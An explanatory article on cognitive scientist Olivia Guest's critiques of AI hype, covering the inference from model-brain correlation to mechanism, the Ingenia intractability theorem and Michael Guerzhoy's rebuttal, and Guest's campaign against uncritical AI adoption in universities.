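# Olivia Guest on AI hype, artificial general intelligence and existential risk

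## Guest's background and first arguments about models and minds, to 2023

Olivia Guest is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and a public critic of the AI industry. Computational cognitive scientists write computer models of mental capacities, such as remembering or sorting things into categories, and compare the models with what people do. Guest is an associate professor of artificial intelligence and also works at Radboud's Donders Institute, a centre for research on the brain and behaviour. On the university's staff page, *Dr O. Guest (Olivia)*, Guest describes modelling work on categories and concepts, and a more philosophical interest in what models contribute to science. Much of Guest's later criticism of AI starts from that interest.

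Much of Guest's writing appears outside journals, and much of it has co-authors, most often Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at the same university. Guest collects joint papers, opinion pieces, podcasts and recorded talks on *Critical AI*, a page of the personal site olivia.science that serves as the main archive. On *critical computer*, a second site from 2026, Guest sets up a "no AI zone" for writing about human learning and opposes current AI outright because it displaces workers and deskills students. Guest posts shorter remarks on Bluesky and used to post them on Twitter.

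### Terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines neural networks as simplified models of the brain, made of many simple units with weights that measure how strongly one unit affects another. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that aims to explain intellectual abilities with such networks. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict text. An engineer may want a neural network that translates text and not care how it does so, while a scientist may offer the same kind of network as an account of how people translate.

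Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ, and this one depends only on what the system can do, not on how it works inside. Anthropomorphism means describing or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or understanding. Computationalism is the view that cognition is, or can be explained as, a form of computation. Someone can hold that view and still doubt that anyone will ever build a mind.

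### The inference from match to mechanism

Guest presented the argument in a talk in October 2021, and the University of Basel (2021) posted the abstract. Guest and Martin (2023) then set out the full argument in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Andrea E. Martin leads a research group on language and computation at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also in Nijmegen.

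Their target is cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that tries to explain how the nervous system produces thought and behaviour and that leans heavily on neural networks. In a typical study, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to people in a brain scanner. They work out which pictures produce similar activity inside the network, do the same for the brain, and check whether the two patterns of similarity line up. If they do, the researchers may write that the network "explains" the brain data. Guest and Martin collect published sentences of this kind and ask what argument would justify them. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

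- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then the model does what humans do.
- The model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
- Therefore the model does what humans do.

The argument has a valid form, modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. The problem is the first premise, which Guest and Martin think nobody in the field would defend if asked outright. The way scientists handle failures supports them. A network that labels ordinary photographs much as people do can label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that people cannot see. If matching people on ordinary photographs guaranteed human-like vision, including immunity to such tricks, the gibbon error would prove that the network had never matched people on ordinary photographs, which is plainly false. Researchers instead say that the network needs different training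 or a different design. In effect, they rely on the premise only when a model succeeds.

The conditional that scientists do accept points the other way, and with it in place the argument becomes:

1. If a model worked the way a mind works, it would match human behaviour.
2. The model matches human behaviour.
3. Therefore the model works the way a mind works.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain would make the street wet, but so would a burst pipe, so a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. Likewise, step 3 needs some reason to think that only a mind-like mechanism could have produced the match.

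Guest and Martin doubt that there is such a reason because of multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They picture two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but you learn nothing about the insides of one by opening the other. It would also be silly to conclude that digital clocks need winding because they show the time, as clockwork clocks do. In their view, people reason the same way when they conclude that networks contain the biological mechanisms of cognition because networks correlate with brain scans, as brains do.

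They accept some generalisations from one case to another. Borrowing an example from the philosopher John Norton, they note that the melting point of one sample of a chemical element holds for all samples, because an element is uniform, while the melting point of one lump of wax is a poor guide to that of other waxes. Nobody yet has a comparable fact to justify generalising between brains and neural networks, since the field is still trying to discover the brain's mechanisms.

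Guest and Martin allow that "it might be the case the model is exactly like human cognition", but they argue that the match alone does not establish it. They also call neural networks useful models, and a model can be useful without giving a mechanism. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard mathematical model of the nerve impulse, accurately described changes in a neuron's voltage but left open how ions cross the membrane. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses this example in distinguishing models that describe inputs and outputs from models that explain them.

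### Two sequels from 2025

*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) offers something like a historical explanation of why a whole field would slip into an inference that few of its members would defend. The paper, which Guest led, appeared in *Psychological Review* in October 2025. It divides connectionism at roughly 2010, when graphics processors made large "deep" networks practical. On Guest and Martin's account, researchers before then built networks mainly to find out what their theories implied. They quote the psychologist James McClelland, who held that a good fit never entitles anyone to declare a model the true explanation of the data. After 2010 the goal shifts towards prediction, and they quote the neuroscientist Josh McDermott saying that the science aims "to be able to predict what systems are going to do".

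If understanding a system means predicting it, then a network that predicts brain activity has already explained it, and the gap criticized in the 2023 paper disappears by definition. This seems to be the later paper's most useful addition. The dividing line is rough, and two quotations cannot show what thousands of researchers believed, but the two ideals of explanation are different. Guest and Martin also see a conflict of interest in technology companies funding scientists and in many models' code and training data being proprietary.

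In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij criticize the idea of "reverse engineering" the mind. Europeans who copied Chinese porcelain needed a material with the same properties as the original, while the Soviet-bloc engineers who copied IBM's System/360 computer needed a machine that ran the same programs, even if its parts were different. They argue that cognitive scientists call the mind a computer but test their models by resemblance, as one would test a copy of porcelain, and that neither method suits the mind because nobody engineered it.

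### Evidence without proof

The obvious reply to the 2023 argument is that hardly any scientific reasoning is deductively valid. Scientists routinely go from "the theory predicts this" and "this happened" to "the theory is more likely to be true", and they are right to. Probability theory gives the exact version. Let S be the claim that a model shares the mind's mechanism and M the observation that it matches human behaviour. Then

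$$\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(\neg S\mid M)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}\times\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(M\mid \neg S)}.$$

If a shared mechanism would guarantee a match, the top of the last fraction is 1, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the bottom, which is the probability that a model with a different mechanism would also match. As an illustration, if S has a starting probability of 10%, a match raises it to about 18% when half of the rival mechanisms would also match, and to about 69% when only one in twenty would.

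Multiple realisability implies that the bottom number is above zero, but not how far above. The number looks large in the clock example because turning two hands is so simple that many kinds of device can do it.

Guest and Martin anticipate part of this. They say they are not recommending deductive rules for inductive problems. They favour abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which they acknowledge has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They worry that the field may not yet have the good candidate explanations that abduction needs. The same problem affects the formula, because nobody can estimate how often rival mechanisms would produce a match without some idea of what those mechanisms are.

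*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) is a recent attempt to shrink the bottom number. Dan Yamins, at Stanford, is a leading figure in comparing networks with brains, and Aran Nayebi works at Carnegie Mellon. They start from the idea that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so two systems that both solve a hard task will probably resemble each other inside. They prove versions of this for pairs of neural networks with similar layered designs. In one, a simple linear formula (plus a constant) converts one network's activity into the other's at two neighbouring layers, and the task forces the first of those layers to make real use of at least *m* of its *d* units. Then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units in that layer must pair off one-to-one with units in the other network. For example, if the task forces the use of 80 out of 100 units, at least 80% pair off. They also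 prove that, for economical solutions to hard tasks, two networks that match linearly at the final layer also match linearly at all the earlier ones.

These results challenge the clock analogy. They also weaken the argument of *Modern Alchemy*, because if good performance on a hard task forces internal resemblance, testing by function and testing by resemblance are no longer rival methods. But the theorems compare one artificial network with another. Applying them to people requires assuming that the brain is a similarly layered and economical solution to the same task, which is much of what Guest and Martin want shown. Yamins and Nayebi themselves write that it is "not obvious" how strongly the observed correlations support a conclusion about convergence. LLMs fit the theorems' conditions even less well, because they learn to predict text, which is at best one part of what people do with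 language, and nothing guarantees that they do it economically.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. Their co-authors include Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Tim Kietzmann, two of the neuroscientists whose sentences Guest and Martin analyse. Doerig and colleagues hold that researchers build several networks that differ in architecture, training data, goal or learning rule, and see which comes closest to the brain and to behaviour, rather than accepting or rejecting a single network as *the* model of the brain. A match is then some evidence for a network because a specific rival did worse.

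They also answer the point about pandas and gibbons by arguing that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It needs auxiliary assumptions, and when it fails, any of them may be at fault. Astronomers who saw planets stray from their predicted paths looked for an unseen planet before giving up on Newton's theory. Researchers can likewise take an adversarial image as evidence that some mechanism is missing without rejecting the whole approach. This seems right as a defence of how scientists treat failures, and Guest and Martin cite the same point about auxiliary assumptions. But it also weakens overconfident claims of success, because a successful prediction cannot identify the correct mechanism any more than a failed one can identify the faulty assumption.

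The philosopher Sam Whitman McGrath and the cognitive scientist Jacob Russin, both at Brown University, question the lesson of the clocks in a different way. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024), they accept that minds could run on many kinds of hardware but argue that studying one kind can still be informative about the mind. Chess can be played with coconuts, so the shape of the pieces is not part of the rules. But for someone working out the rules by watching a game, the identical shape of the front-row pieces is a strong clue that they all move alike. Looking inside a neural network may give similar clues about human cognition, provided that someone then tests them against people.

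The remaining disagreement is about degree, as some critics of network models acknowledge. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) grants that deep networks will play an important role in modelling vision, but disputes how researchers measure the match with humans and blames marketing hype for part of the overclaiming. Guest and Martin's objection holds against a paper that infers "the brain works like this" directly from a correlation, but it is much weaker against one that compares rival models and reports which did best.

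### What follows for chatbots

Guest and Martin discuss chatbots through the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a person conversing with it can tell it from a human. They think the test is useful for engineers who want software that people can talk to easily, but that using it to conclude that a machine thinks as a person does repeats the fallacy, with conversation in place of brain scans. A human-like mind would produce fluent, apologetic or thoughtful-sounding text, but training on a vast amount of human writing might also produce it by some other route.

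Researchers can report a likeness without making that leap. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people's accuracy and reaction times with the behaviour of reasoning models, LLMs that work through a problem in text before answering. The paper treats the alignment as evidence of shared computational constraints, but adds that this doesn't justify anthropomorphising the models or trusting their output more.

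None of this shows what a chatbot is unable to do. The digital clock has no springs but keeps excellent time. People can find out whether an LLM can translate a contract or find a bug in a program by checking its output, whatever they conclude about the mechanism. A strange, unhuman error is good evidence of an unhuman method but fairly weak evidence about that method's limits. Likewise, if AGI is defined by abilities, a system could in principle have all of them and work nothing like a brain.

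Guest's later writing sometimes goes further than the 2023 paper. In a 2025 post that olivia.science quotes, Guest, van Rooij and two colleagues attribute the idea that human-like systems are "a sensible or possible goal" to circular reasoning and anthropomorphism. The 2023 paper cannot support the claim that this goal is impossible, since it expressly leaves open that a model might be just like human cognition. For that claim, Guest and van Rooij rely on a separate mathematical proof about how hard it is to learn human-like behaviour from data.

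## The 2023–2024 argument that AGI cannot be built by machine learning

The proof appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) posted as a preprint in August 2023. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the final version about a year later (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). Guest is the second of six authors. The others, Iris van Rooij, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich, between them work in cognitive science, neuroscience, logic, computer science and philosophy.

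They accept computationalism for the sake of argument. If cognition is computation, then some program behaves as people do, and a computer could in principle run it. They reject the further claim that engineers will soon find such a program by training on human data. They argue that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. If a method takes *n*³ steps, doubling the length of the input multiplies the number of steps by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, each added bit doubles the number, and a 300-bit input requires more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

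### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows, each one a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can also use any machine learning method, including those not yet invented, at no cost.

Formally, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits and a behaviour is another string of bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a human might display in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, for an algorithm *A* that does better than chance. If its success rate is the probability that it picks a behaviour in *B*ₛ when the situation is drawn at random, the requirement is

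$$\text{success rate}-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\ \ge\ \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance level. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human ones, an algorithm that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time. Ingenia has to beat that by ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². With situations of 10,000 bits and a margin of 1/*n*, a success rate of 5.01% is enough. Ingenia's method only has to work with probability δ(*n*), which may shrink in the same slow way.

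The bar is this low on purpose, because if even a 5.01% imitation of a person is intractable, a good imitation must be too.

### Why a huge number of situations is not enough

There are so many possible situations that a proof may seem unnecessary. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, twenty-word messages. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a lookup table of these messages would need billions of Earths even if each entry took only one atom. Any real set of training examples covers almost none of them.

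But a learner has no need of a table if the behaviour follows a simple enough rule. Suppose people call a message rude exactly when it contains at least one word from a certain list, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can start by suspecting all 1,000 words and then cross out every word that turns up in a polite message. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but by a standard result of learning theory the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of that figure:

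$$\frac{\ln 2^{1000}+\ln 100}{0.01}\approx 70{,}000.$$

With that many random examples, the learner can be 99% sure that its list misjudges at most 1% of new messages. So 70,000 examples are enough in a space of 10⁶⁰.

Now suppose instead that one bit of each message's encrypted version, made with a secret key, determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The messages are the same, and anyone who has the key can compute the answer with a short, fast program. But nobody knows an efficient way to learn this rule from examples, or even to do noticeably better than guessing, because cryptographers design ciphers to prevent that.

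The difficulty therefore depends on how the outputs relate to the inputs, and counting inputs cannot settle it.

### The theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues derive their result from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which does not involve human beings. The solver receives a size limit *k* and examples that each pair an *n*-bit string with a one-bit label. It must determine which of two cases holds, and is promised that one of them does. Either some efficient program within the size limit predicts the label every time, or no program within the limit, however slow, does better than a coin flip by more than a negligible amount.

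In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so far apart. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. This class includes many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have found no fast method.

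The rest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia had a tractable learning method.
2. Feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly have produced something that beats a coin flip by a measurable margin. If none exists, no run can have done so.
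5. The best program's score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance, which is supposed to be intractable. So Ingenia has no such method.

The repetition in step 3 is feasible because the numbers of runs and examples it needs, though large, grow polynomially with *n*. If *n* = 10,000 and both the success rate per run and the margin over chance are as small as 1/*n*, then 50,000 runs give a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and a few billion fresh examples per program are enough to tell a real margin from luck.

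This is the paper's "Ingenia Theorem". It depends on the unproven assumption that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even by methods that use randomness. Most computer scientists believe this assumption is true, so it is not the argument's weak point.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one open-ended capacity such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the capacities one by one wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make the parts and join them would be a tractable way to make the whole. In their view, the systems that companies produce are "decoys" that look human only until somebody tests them properly.

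### Guerzhoy's objection

In November 2024, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto published a short rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published a version in 2026. Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that the reduction is mathematically valid but argues that it concerns the wrong problem.

The trouble is in step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern at all, so long as a computer can generate them efficiently. For the proof to go through, Ingenia's method must cope with every such pattern, ciphers included. But Ingenia only set out to learn human behaviour, which is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could do well on human data and fail on ciphers,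 and the proof would have nothing against it. Write $\mathcal H$ for the distribution of human behaviour. Then what the paper proves and what it needs are

$$\forall M\ \exists \mathcal D:\ M \text{ fails on } \mathcal D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall M:\ M \text{ fails on } \mathcal H,$$

where *M* ranges over tractable methods. The left-hand statement does not imply the right-hand one.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in specific cases, so showing that a specific case is hard requires examining that case. A delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through 50 towns faces an NP-hard problem, which means that no method is fast on every possible map if the usual assumption holds. But if all 50 towns lie along one straight road, the driver can go to one end, then to the other, and then home. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false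 values that meet a list of conditions, which is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables.

Guerzhoy also shows that without that step, the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in it depends on the data being human, so one could replace "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and prove that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. Guerzhoy's other example is learning to separate dark images from bright ones by their average intensity. This is easy for images of any size, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable. The second example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet photographs have a limited size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows with size.

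Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they say Ingenia's task is easier in every respect than that of real engineers. It is easier in most respects, but much harder in one, because Ingenia's method must work on every distribution. They give no proof that the simplifications outweigh this requirement.

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out repairing the proof, but describes several barriers. One is that a theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Van Rooij has stressed on Twitter that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows strings that no person would be likely to produce, and labels that come from cryptographic functions.

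Another possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, some of which produce outputs that are very hard to predict from examples. But people have small working memories and do such work with pen and paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret pad they never see.

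Inductive bias is a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best for all patterns, but one whose bias suits the data can succeed where a blind search would fail. Convolutional networks learn from photographs easily because their design suits the structure of natural images. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution gave them a suitable bias. Perhaps nobody will ever find a good bias for training an AGI, but the theorem does not show this.

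Guerzhoy's remark that a good model exists for any particular computable function leads to an even more awkward problem. If human behaviour is one fixed distribution, and if some program of the permitted size reproduces it, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then one very fast method is to ignore the data and print that program. No one knows how to write the program, but computational complexity is about whether a fast method exists, and here one does. The problem restricted to actual human behaviour is therefore formally easy, and a hardness proof would have to cover a family of possible human behaviours and show that it contains hard cases. This doesn't help an engineer, but it does suggest that complexity theory is a poor tool for deciding whether people can build one particular thing.

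The objection looks decisive against the paper's main claim, which van Rooij and Guest have continued to make. In a 2026 article for psychologists, they cite the theorem as showing that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and they do not address Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. They slightly weakened one phrase, changing the preprint's statement that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition to "cannot realistically" in the published article.

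### Impossible, intractable, inevitable

That change matters because people often cite the theorem as proof that AGI is impossible. The theorem could not show this even if it held for human data, because it assumes that a suitable program exists. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) does argue for impossibility, holding that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems involved. That is close to the opposite of computationalism, so the two arguments cannot share premises.

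If the theorem did apply to human data, it would support the claim that learning human-like behaviour from samples of that behaviour is intractable. Even then, it would not imply any timeline, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as inputs get longer, not how much is needed at any given length. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, criticizes similar arguments for leaving out constant factors and additional resources. AI systems can also learn from sources other than samples of human behaviour. For example, a program can learn from a game by playing it thousands of times and keeping what wins, but the formal problem does not cover this kind of learning.

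Without the theorem, intractability is an open question. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, offers a reason to doubt it. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumption about NP is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened. This is a good argument against intractability in a broad sense, but it is limited because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it didn't work from a dataset of human behaviour. A process can also be tractable in complexity theory and still cost far more than any company could pay.

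The claim that AGI is not inevitable is modest and does not depend on the theorem. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That demand is fair if "inevitable" is taken literally, but most people who use the word about a technology mean "very likely", and such a forecast needs evidence rather than a proof. Whether AGI is *imminent* is a separate question, and without the theorem it depends entirely on such evidence.

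Van Rooij and colleagues coin the word "makeism" for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Their objection to this view does not depend on the theorem. It would hold even if someone built an AGI because, as Guest and Martin argued, a system that matches human behaviour need not share the mechanism behind it. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend using computational ideas to sharpen and test theories of cognition instead, for example by checking whether a proposed mental process could run in a realistic time.

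### The theorem and the systems of late 2026

As pure mathematics, the theorem did not rule out anything that has since happened, because it is about arbitrary distributions and nobody has built a system that learns those. Van Rooij and colleagues' interpretation of it is easier to challenge. They write that existing AI systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard, which was only slightly better than chance. But when the paper came out, chatbots were already giving answers that a person might write, to inputs much longer than twenty words, and almost no random string of letters would be such an answer. They accept that the problem may be solvable for "trivially simple situations", but it is hard to see how ordinary conversation could count as one.

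Elsewhere, the paper predicts that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves. This is compatible with almost any level of performance, since a system that behaves like a person in 99.9% of the 10⁶⁰ twenty-word situations would still be wrong in 10⁵⁷ of them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of general ability, made up of small, unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out by acting, without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.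 Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

A rise from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months would be unexpected from a method at a dead end. The result bears directly on part of what van Rooij and colleagues mean by AGI, the ability to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". But ARC-AGI-3 covers only a limited sample of new problems in a single format, and it includes nothing like their own example of a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent left the room angry, and years later uses the episode in a novel.

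The paper also conflates human-level with human-like in the phrase "human(-like or -level)". Its formal problem measures only likeness, meaning whether a human might display a given behaviour. A system could fail that test by solving every puzzle in a way no person would, or by producing a mathematical proof beyond any human, as AI systems arguably began to do in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 measures what a system can do, so a perfect score neither meets the paper's formal standard nor shows that the standard matters for AGI as most forecasters define it.

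Those forecasters now expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the paper's informal definition. Shane Legg, another co-founder, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both have a stake in the company's success and could easily be wrong about the date, but the Ingenia Theorem gives no reason to think they are. Failure on a task more open-ended than a puzzle set would be a better reason for doubt. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test of this kind, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether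 it arrives at general relativity.

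## AI hype as industry marketing, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Guest took the criticism of AI hype to university boards and the press. On 27 June, Guest, van Rooij and 29 other academics published an open letter to Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). It asked the universities to keep AI products out of their software, ban them from student assignments, reconsider financial ties with AI companies and stop "normalising the AI hype", and said the products "do not have the advertised capacities". The letter has 2,078 signatures, but in July 2026 Guest noted that Radboud's executive board had not replied in a year. Two weeks after the original, a counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), shared the concern for scientific integrity but denied that AI prevents people from working independently and transparently.

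*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper by Guest, Suarez and 16 colleagues, with van Rooij as last author, makes the case more fully. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and the journal *Digital Culture & Education* published it in 2026. Interviews followed, including The Disrupted Science Podcast's *Safeguarding Science from AI* (2025) and The Data Fix's *Hollowed, with Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and Andrea Reyes Elizondo* (2026). In *Hollowed*, the three discuss the risk that AI will hollow out universities and then society.

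The teaching side of the campaign is Critical AI Literacy (CAIL), a Radboud project whose members include Guest. The website olivia.science defines CAIL as the knowledge people need "to tell apart nonsense hype from true theoretical computer scientific claims". This standard is demanding because people who meet it should accept true claims about AI as readily as they reject false ones.

### How hype works, on this account

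Guest and colleagues hold that people deliberately use phrases like "generative AI" to "dazzle and sidestep scrutiny". The word "AI" covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, programs that play chess and programs that write emails. A salesperson could tell a university that it should buy a chatbot licence because AI is speeding up drug research. This argument switches from one technology to another, and a listener will only notice by asking which program did what.

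This seems right, though "by design" is harder to support. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates to a 1955 proposal for a summer study, written by John McCarthy and other researchers decades before companies sold chatbots. Vagueness is also a problem for critics, because "AI is useless to universities" is as unclear as "AI is transforming universities".

In *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Radboud University's press release for the preprint, the researchers call the inevitability of AI a marketing frame. Guest adds that large numbers of students would favour a ban on ChatGPT and similar tools in universities. If so, universities could refuse to adopt these products, whatever vendors say. Whether the technology will keep improving is a separate question, and a university's refusal has almost no effect on it.

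The position paper also uses old quotations to show that AI has caused similar excitement before, and *70 years of AI hype* (2025) collects several of them. In 1985 the writer Tom Athanasiou said that the culture of AI "thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures". McCarthy's group thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer towards machines that use language and solve problems "now reserved for humans". Their estimate was wrong by decades, but programs in 2026 can hold conversations and have solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. The quotation is therefore good evidence that AI researchers misjudge dates, but it does little to show that their goals are out of reach.

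*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which Guest cites, compares how tobacco and technology companies use research funding to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer what individual scientists work on, and find academics who are receptive to the company's views. *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI"), written in Dutch by van Rooij alone (2025), says that close financial ties between companies and universities undermine the independence of science. This can happen without anyone lying, since a researcher who hopes for a second grant may never get round to the question that would embarrass the sponsor. The argument about funding is probably the best-supported part of the account, but it shows a risk of distortion, and the amount of actual distortion has to be established case by case.

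The last part is that defenders of AI dismiss critics as enemies of science. The evidence for this is mostly personal experience. In a Bluesky exchange with Guest, for example, someone complains that people who question the hype are "somehow instantly anti-science". People surely do say such things, but it is hard to show that a colleague's insult results from industry marketing.

### The tobacco comparison

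The letter and the position paper both compare AI companies to the tobacco and oil industries. Guest (2026) takes the comparison further in *We've been here before!*, a web page dated 18 February. Guest writes that companies have often lied to sell products, that there is no reason to assume AI companies are different, and that there is "much to make us think they are *knowingly* misleading us".

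The proof of intent in the tobacco industry came from lawsuits that made companies' internal documents public. Guest quotes Annamaria Baba and colleagues, who used such documents to study the industry's political strategy. They report that in the 1990s Philip Morris started a ten-year "sound science" campaign to create controversy about evidence that toxins in the environment cause disease. Guest also quotes a 2024 article by Irene van den Berg and colleagues on tobacco companies' investments in makers of medicines. Philip Morris International, for example, owned Vectura, which produces an inhaler for lung disease, from 2021 until the end of 2024.

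Guest offers no comparable document for AI. Guest's evidence is that the industry funds researchers and institutes, that the resulting conflicts of interest often go unacknowledged, and that other industries have behaved badly. On whether AI companies are any different, Guest asks, "Why should they be?" The track record of other industries is a fair reason to be suspicious, but it can't show whether an AI company is lying or believes its own advertising. Showing that a company knowingly misled people would take something like an internal test in which a product failed at a task before the company advertised that it could do it.

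The comparison with tobacco is also weaker for some claims than for others. Smokers could not feel their risk of cancer rising, so they depended on researchers to tell them, and the industry could profit for decades by obscuring the evidence. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code can often see within minutes whether it runs. False claims about what AI can do are easier to expose than false claims about the harms of cigarettes. The comparison works better for slow harms. If students who rely on chatbots gradually lose the ability to write, they and their teachers may not notice for years, and industry-funded research on the question would deserve the suspicion that Guest recommends.

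Another difference is that tobacco companies played down the dangers of their product, while AI executives often talk up the dangers of theirs. Guest and other critics regard such warnings as marketing too. Some people who take those dangers seriously also find the tobacco comparison useful. According to Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark, who warns of an AI catastrophe, recommended the Abdallas' study to the magazine's writer.

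### Calculators, alarm clocks and chatbots

Critics who find the term "AI" too vague need a better definition, and Guest proposes one in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026), which first appeared as a preprint in July 2025. The paper defines AI as a relationship between people and technology that "outsources to machines or algorithms some part, however small, of human cognitive labour". Under this definition, the artefact must appear to do the mental work, whatever is going on inside it.

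By this definition an alarm clock is AI. Before people had alarm clocks, some paid a "knocker-upper" to wake them. Guest mentions Mary Smith, who was still waking London dockers with a peashooter in 1931. A saw is not AI, because the person sawing still does the work.

The second step is to ask what the relationship does to people. Guest distinguishes three types, which can overlap:

| | Enhancement | Replacement | Displacement |
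|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
| Effect on people's skills | They gain new ones | None | They lose skills or never learn them |
| Hidden human labour | Possible | Minimal | Maximal |
| Example | An abacus | A calculator, for an adult who can add | A chatbot that writes an essay |

A calculator shows how the scheme works. An adult who uses one to add two numbers has to know the numbers, know that the operation is addition, and press the right keys. The calculator does the rest, and the adult can still add without it. Guest labels this replacement in the table, but describes it in the text as more likely enhancement. A child who hasn't learned to add gets the same answers from the same calculator, but avoids learning arithmetic and is stuck as soon as a sum is too big for the display. This is displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from young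 children. The machine is identical in both cases, so whether the relationship is harmful depends on the user's situation.

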